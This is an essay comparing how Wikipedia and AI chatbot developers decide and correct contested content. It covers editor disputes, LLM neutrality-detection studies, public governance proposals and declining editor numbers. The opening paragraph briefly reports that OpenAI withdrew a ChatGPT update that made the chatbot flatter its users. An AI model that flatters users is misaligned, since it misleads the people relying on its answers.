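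Developers can reverse a change to a model, but doing so affects everything the model does. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of ChatGPT after withdrawing an update that had made the chatbot flatter its users. To undo one sentence about a dam, the developer would have to write a special instruction or change what the model finds when it searches. Wikipedia also lets people who disagree with an edit reverse it, so Ben could undo Ana's edit without asking permission, while users of a chatbot cannot undo anything.

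### Penalties and the right to leave

Wikipedia's penalties work on people who want to keep editing. A banned editor loses a reputation built over years, and other editors can see the record that led to the ban. A developer can retrain a model that gives bad answers, but the model has no standing in a community to lose. The employees who choose sources and write system prompts do have something to lose, but companies seldom name them, so an outsider who finds a slanted instruction usually can't tell who wrote it.

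One substitute is for a developer to stop fetching pages from a website that keeps publishing falsehoods, much as Wikipedia's editors deprecate a newspaper. The other is for customers, courts and governments to penalise the AI company, for instance through the neutrality terms that American agencies now write into their contracts. Both penalise a whole website or company for a fault that may be one person's.

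How useful the right to leave is depends on what people can take with them. Anyone may copy Wikipedia's articles, their histories and the site's rules. OpenAI has put its Model Spec in the public domain, so a rival could adopt those rules, but it could not copy the model OpenAI trained with them. Users can easily switch to another chatbot, which puts some pressure on the developer but only lets them choose between companies.

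Models whose developers publish the weights (the model's internal numbers), such as DeepSeek's R1, come closer to Wikipedia. A group that dislikes R1's answers can download it, retrain it and run its own version. But the group doesn't get the training text or the reasons for the developer's choices, so it can change an answer without learning where the old one came from.

### Can a model apply the neutrality rule itself?

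A service would need fewer of these mechanisms if its model could judge neutrality as well as Wikipedia's editors do. Two studies have tested this on the same collection of sentences, which editors changed between 2004 and 2019, citing neutrality as the reason. The model has to classify one sentence at a time as biased or neutral.

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model could identify biased sentences. The best result was 64% accuracy. Only half the sentences were biased, but GPT-3.5 called 83% of them biased when it had no examples and 59% when it had ten examples from the same subject. Mistral's model called too few biased. Including Wikipedia's policy in the instructions made no reliable difference to any of the models.

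The models seemed to rely on signs such as strongly subjective adjectives. They were better at rewriting than at detection, but GPT-4 added more words than it removed, while editors did the reverse. A Wikipedian would have to check the additions for invented facts.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, 2026) tested three Claude models on 400 sentences. When the instructions didn't mention the neutrality policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called 378 of the sentences neutral and was right 51.75% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the instructions included the policy and an explanation of each principle, it was right 69% of the time, the best result in the study. It still missed 64 of the 201 biased sentences and wrongly flagged 60 of the 199 neutral ones. The written policy helped this model far more than it had helped the older ones.

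Neither study measured how often two experienced editors would agree with each other, so it is unclear how good 69% is. In both tests, the right answer is what one editor did to a sentence, and another editor might have left it alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people who had to find the biased word in such sentences succeeded only 37% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 is nearly as good as an editor if editors agree on 75% of sentences, but poor if they agree on 95%. Stronger models released since then would probably score higher, though no model can score much above the rate at which editors agree.

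Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the editors on about 27% of the 81 political sentences and on nine of the 14 medical ones. Fourteen sentences are too few to prove anything, but the difference may arise because political bias often shows in loaded words, while a doctor's justified certainty can look like advocacy.

Neither test covers proportion, the part of the rule that causes the hardest disputes. No one can tell from a single sentence whether an article gives a view too much space. To decide whether the figure of 110 deaths deserves a sentence or a clause, a model would have to find the histories of the dam, judge which are reliable and see how many accept each number. AI may be good at the reading, since it could read twenty histories while Ana reads a chapter. But Wikipedia's editors and Larry Sanger disagree about which histories should count, and reading faster doesn't resolve that disagreement.

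### Public control of the sources

If models need help from people, the public could have a say at several points, though probably not in training. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) calls for the people AI affects to help design it, but concedes that the largest models involve costs that "no community-based process can realistically overcome". It concentrates on systems that others build on those models. There, the public could influence the sources a service uses, its written rules, or its answers on contested topics.

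Volunteers already govern Wikipedia, one of the main sources for AI answers. The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies a live stream of Wikipedia's changes and a copy of each language edition, updated hourly, so a correction to the dam article could reach an AI service the same day. The service could also pass on the editors' warnings about the article, such as a notice that they dispute its neutrality. Henner proposes that Wikimedia also sell confidence ratings for individual claims and real-time fact-checks.

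Volunteers would have to produce those ratings, and the Foundation doesn't have enough volunteers for the work they do now. AI might help with the upkeep. Elmqvist and colleagues describe Wikinsert, a browser tool that shades the sentences in a Wikipedia article most relevant to another subject, so that an editor can see where a link or a mention might go. The tool doesn't edit the article. In a preliminary study, five editors worked its suggestions into their habits without needing to know how the model reached them. All five were already involved in developing AI for Wikipedia, so the study is weak evidence of how sceptical editors would react.

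Requiring chatbots to follow Wikipedia on contested subjects would also make Wikipedia a more tempting target, because whoever won an argument on a talk page would shape the answers in hundreds of millions of private conversations. Kharazian and colleagues list a Wikipedia edition's value as a target among the three conditions for a takeover. Even with a fair article as its source, a model can write an unfair answer.

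### Public control of the rules

Public panels have already helped to write rules for chatbots, but the companies kept the right to ignore those rules. In a paper on AI in schools, Li and colleagues propose removing that right. A non-profit foundation would hold the system in trust, under a charter that prevents its sale. Teachers and researchers would maintain an "open cognitive graph", which records which ideas a pupil needs before others, which mistakes pupils commonly make, and who added each item on what evidence. The language model would write the replies to pupils, but it would have to follow the graph.

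The map has a trunk, which holds what the field agrees on, and branches, where groups of teachers keep their own versions. An academic committee looks after the trunk, and a community council represents the people who maintain and use the branches. The paper illustrates this with an invented case in which pupils get stuck between thinking of energy as something an object has and understanding that a system conserves it.

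1. Science teachers propose two steps in between, on how energy moves and where a system ends.
2. Software checks that the change creates no circles, in which each idea requires the other.
3. Researchers compare the proposal with what they know about how children learn, and some classes try it.
4. The teachers adopt it in their branch and later submit it to the committee.
5. The committee accepts it, every branch receives it, and a public log records the reasons.

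If a change does harm, the committee can restore the previous version. This system would give pupils a shared text, a history, a way to object and a way to undo changes, all of which chatbots lack. Nobody has built it, and Li and colleagues admit that it would be slower than a company and open to political pressure.

The design suits school physics better than contested content. Where scholars disagree, the map would keep rival branches without any ruling on which is right, so somebody would still have to choose which branch a pupil gets. Li and colleagues also want the model to label each step of its reasoning, such as the theorem it used to find the side of a triangle, so that software can check it against the map. A historian's judgement about deaths from contaminated water doesn't rest on a theorem, so software couldn't check it in the same way.

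### A public record of answers

The remaining option is to govern the answers themselves. No developer appears to do this yet, but the parts exist. A developer would choose the contested questions that people ask most, publish its standard answer to each with the sources, and record the date of and reason for every change. Anyone could object in public. A panel that the developer could not dismiss would rule on serious objections and publish its reasoning. Outsiders would ask the chatbot the same questions in different wordings, from ordinary accounts, to check whether people get the published answer.

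Wikipedia is short of people to judge objections, and its unpaid closers avoid the angriest disputes. An AI company could pay people to do this work. If 500 questions drew a total of 1,000 serious objections a year and each objection took five hours to judge, the panel would need 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford that.

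Independence would be harder to copy. A panel funded by one company will not reassure people who distrust that company, and lobbies and governments would try to influence a list of official answers. Grokipedia's months of silence also suggest that the rules should say what happens when nobody rules on an objection. For instance, they could require the chatbot to mention the dispute until somebody rules on it.

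The record would not cover a long conversation in which a user gradually pushes the model away from the published answer. But Ana and Ben could argue over the record, and reversing the answer to one question would not change the rest of the model.

### One question, four ways of deciding

Whether the death penalty deters murder is a contested question. In 2003, three economists estimated that each execution in the United States prevented about 18 murders. Others showed that small changes in method greatly changed the figure. In 2012, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. Suppose the text readers get states as fact that each execution prevents 18 murders.

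| Decided by | Who that is in practice | What the public sees | How someone can correct the 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Whoever argues on the talk page, and a closer if they ask for one | The article, its sources, its history and the argument | Edit the article and cite the committee |
| Professional editors | A specialist and a staff editor | The article, and who answers for it | Write to the editors |
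| A developer | Staff who write rules and choose sources, and the people or models that grade answers | A private answer, and some of the rules | Press the feedback button |
| Cross-divide approval | A sample of the death penalty's supporters and opponents | The winning answer, and its approval on each side | Enter a better answer in a new survey |

Volunteers would probably fix the main article on capital punishment quickly, because many editors watch it and a review of all the studies outranks any one of them. A page about executions in a single state might stay wrong for years, as the article on the Warsaw camp did. If a determined editor defended the figure of 18, a request for comment might take weeks and still end without a decision.

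A criminologist writing for Britannica would be less likely to make the mistake. If she did, one email could be enough to get it corrected, and a chatbot that answered only from her article would then change its answer too. But if she wrongly rejected a reader's correction, the reader could appeal only to her employer.

The developer can act fastest. Its staff could add an instruction or drop a bad source the same afternoon and change the answer for everybody, but they don't have to, and the reader who complained may never hear back. The developer's rule could also mislead readers. Anthropic asks its models for several perspectives where the evidence is unsettled. A model might follow that rule by presenting the study that found 18 beside one that found no effect, as if readers should choose between them, when the committee's point was that neither kind of study can answer the question.

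Cross-divide approval has the same weakness in a stronger form. An answer that cites each side's favourite study might win approval from 70% of supporters and 70% of opponents, while one that says the research is inconclusive might win 60% of each, because it helps neither side's case. The survey would choose the first answer, and nothing in the procedure checks the 18.

Approval from both sides works much better for the question of whether a state should execute murderers than for the question of deterrence. No source can settle the moral question, and the people who hold a moral position are best placed to judge whether an answer describes it fairly. A service could use the research to decide what it says about deterrence, and check its account of the moral arguments with people on both sides.

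### Where the next editors come from

Any of these arrangements that draws on Wikipedia needs people to keep writing it. Henner says people usually become contributors when they read an article, notice an error or a gap, and click "edit". In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion monthly readers and about 273,000 editors, or roughly one editor for every 5,500 readers. It adds that nearly 90% of visitors have historically arrived through Google, whose AI summaries now answer many questions before anyone clicks.

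If a fixed share of readers became editors, losing 8% of readers would mean losing about 22,000 editors. The true loss is probably smaller, because people who want only a date or a spelling are the most likely to stay with the chatbot and were the least likely to edit.

The number of Wikipedia editors began to fall long before AI answers existed. The Foundation's count of people making at least five edits a month peaked at 54,510 in March 2007 and had dropped to about 40,000 by 2009, according to ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'*. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider measure, the number of registered people editing English Wikipedia's articles each month, and finds that it had fallen by about 69% by mid-2025. Henner reports that new registrations across Wikimedia's sites fell from 317,000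 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, and says AI sped up the decline but did not start it.

Participation in governing the site has fallen even faster. At its peak, about 7% of English Wikipedia's active editors took part in discussions of policies and similar project pages, according to Reeves and colleagues. By June 2025, 0.8% did. These editors decide what neutrality means in practice, so a service that relied on Wikipedia's judgement would depend on a shrinking group.

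It is harder to say how much of the recent loss is due to AI. Reeves and colleagues compared editing of discussion and policy pages with editing of articles before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Edits to policy and other project pages immediately fell by 22% relative to article edits, but the long-term trend did not change. This method can't detect harm to article editing itself because it uses article editing as the baseline, so an equal percentage drop in both kinds of editing would not show up.

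*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) found that new, popular articles whose content ChatGPT could largely reproduce lost more views and editing after its release than articles it reproduced badly. The evidence is stronger for views than for editing, as *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) notes in summarising the study.

The clearest damage is on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Song and colleagues cite several studies that found that the number of questions fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared. Each question is itself a contribution, so the site loses one whenever a programmer asks a chatbot instead. Wikipedia loses readers first, and the resulting loss of editors may not show up in the figures for years.

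AI also helps some newcomers start editing, but they have to reach Wikipedia first. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that chatbots made it easier for newcomers to start. One, who is not a native English speaker, had ChatGPT proofread his writing, which English Wikipedia's 2026 ban still allows.

### What the AI companies pay

On 15 January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers of the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service, alongside Google and several smaller firms. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Wikipedia's articles remain free to everyone, and the companies pay for fast, reliable delivery. MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* notes that the announcement gave no prices, so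 outsiders can't tell whether the payments match the costs.

Wikimedia's small donors have in effect been paying for AI companies' downloads. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) reports that the bandwidth people and programs use to download Wikimedia's images and video has risen by 50% since January 2024, and that bots account for 65% of the most expensive traffic.

Khattar and Kostakis worry that if a few AI companies supply much of the Foundation's budget, the companies can threaten to leave, and the Foundation may start to make plans to suit them. They propose a levy on heavy commercial use, a limit on the share of the budget that can come from one client or industry, and a say for volunteers in the terms. They would also reserve some of the money for smaller language editions. The limit is sensible, but it works only if the Foundation publishes the amounts it receives.

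Payments can replace donations from readers who no longer see the banner, but they can't replace the editors some of those readers would have become. Ana became an editor because she opened the article on the dam and thought its number was wrong. If she had asked a chatbot instead, she might have objected only to the chatbot, and the number in the article would still be 41. A service could offer to post her objection on the article's talk page, under her name and with her source. Wikipedia's editors might not welcome this at first, since they already have more machine-written text than they can check, but talk pages are meant for objections from people who will answer questions about them.
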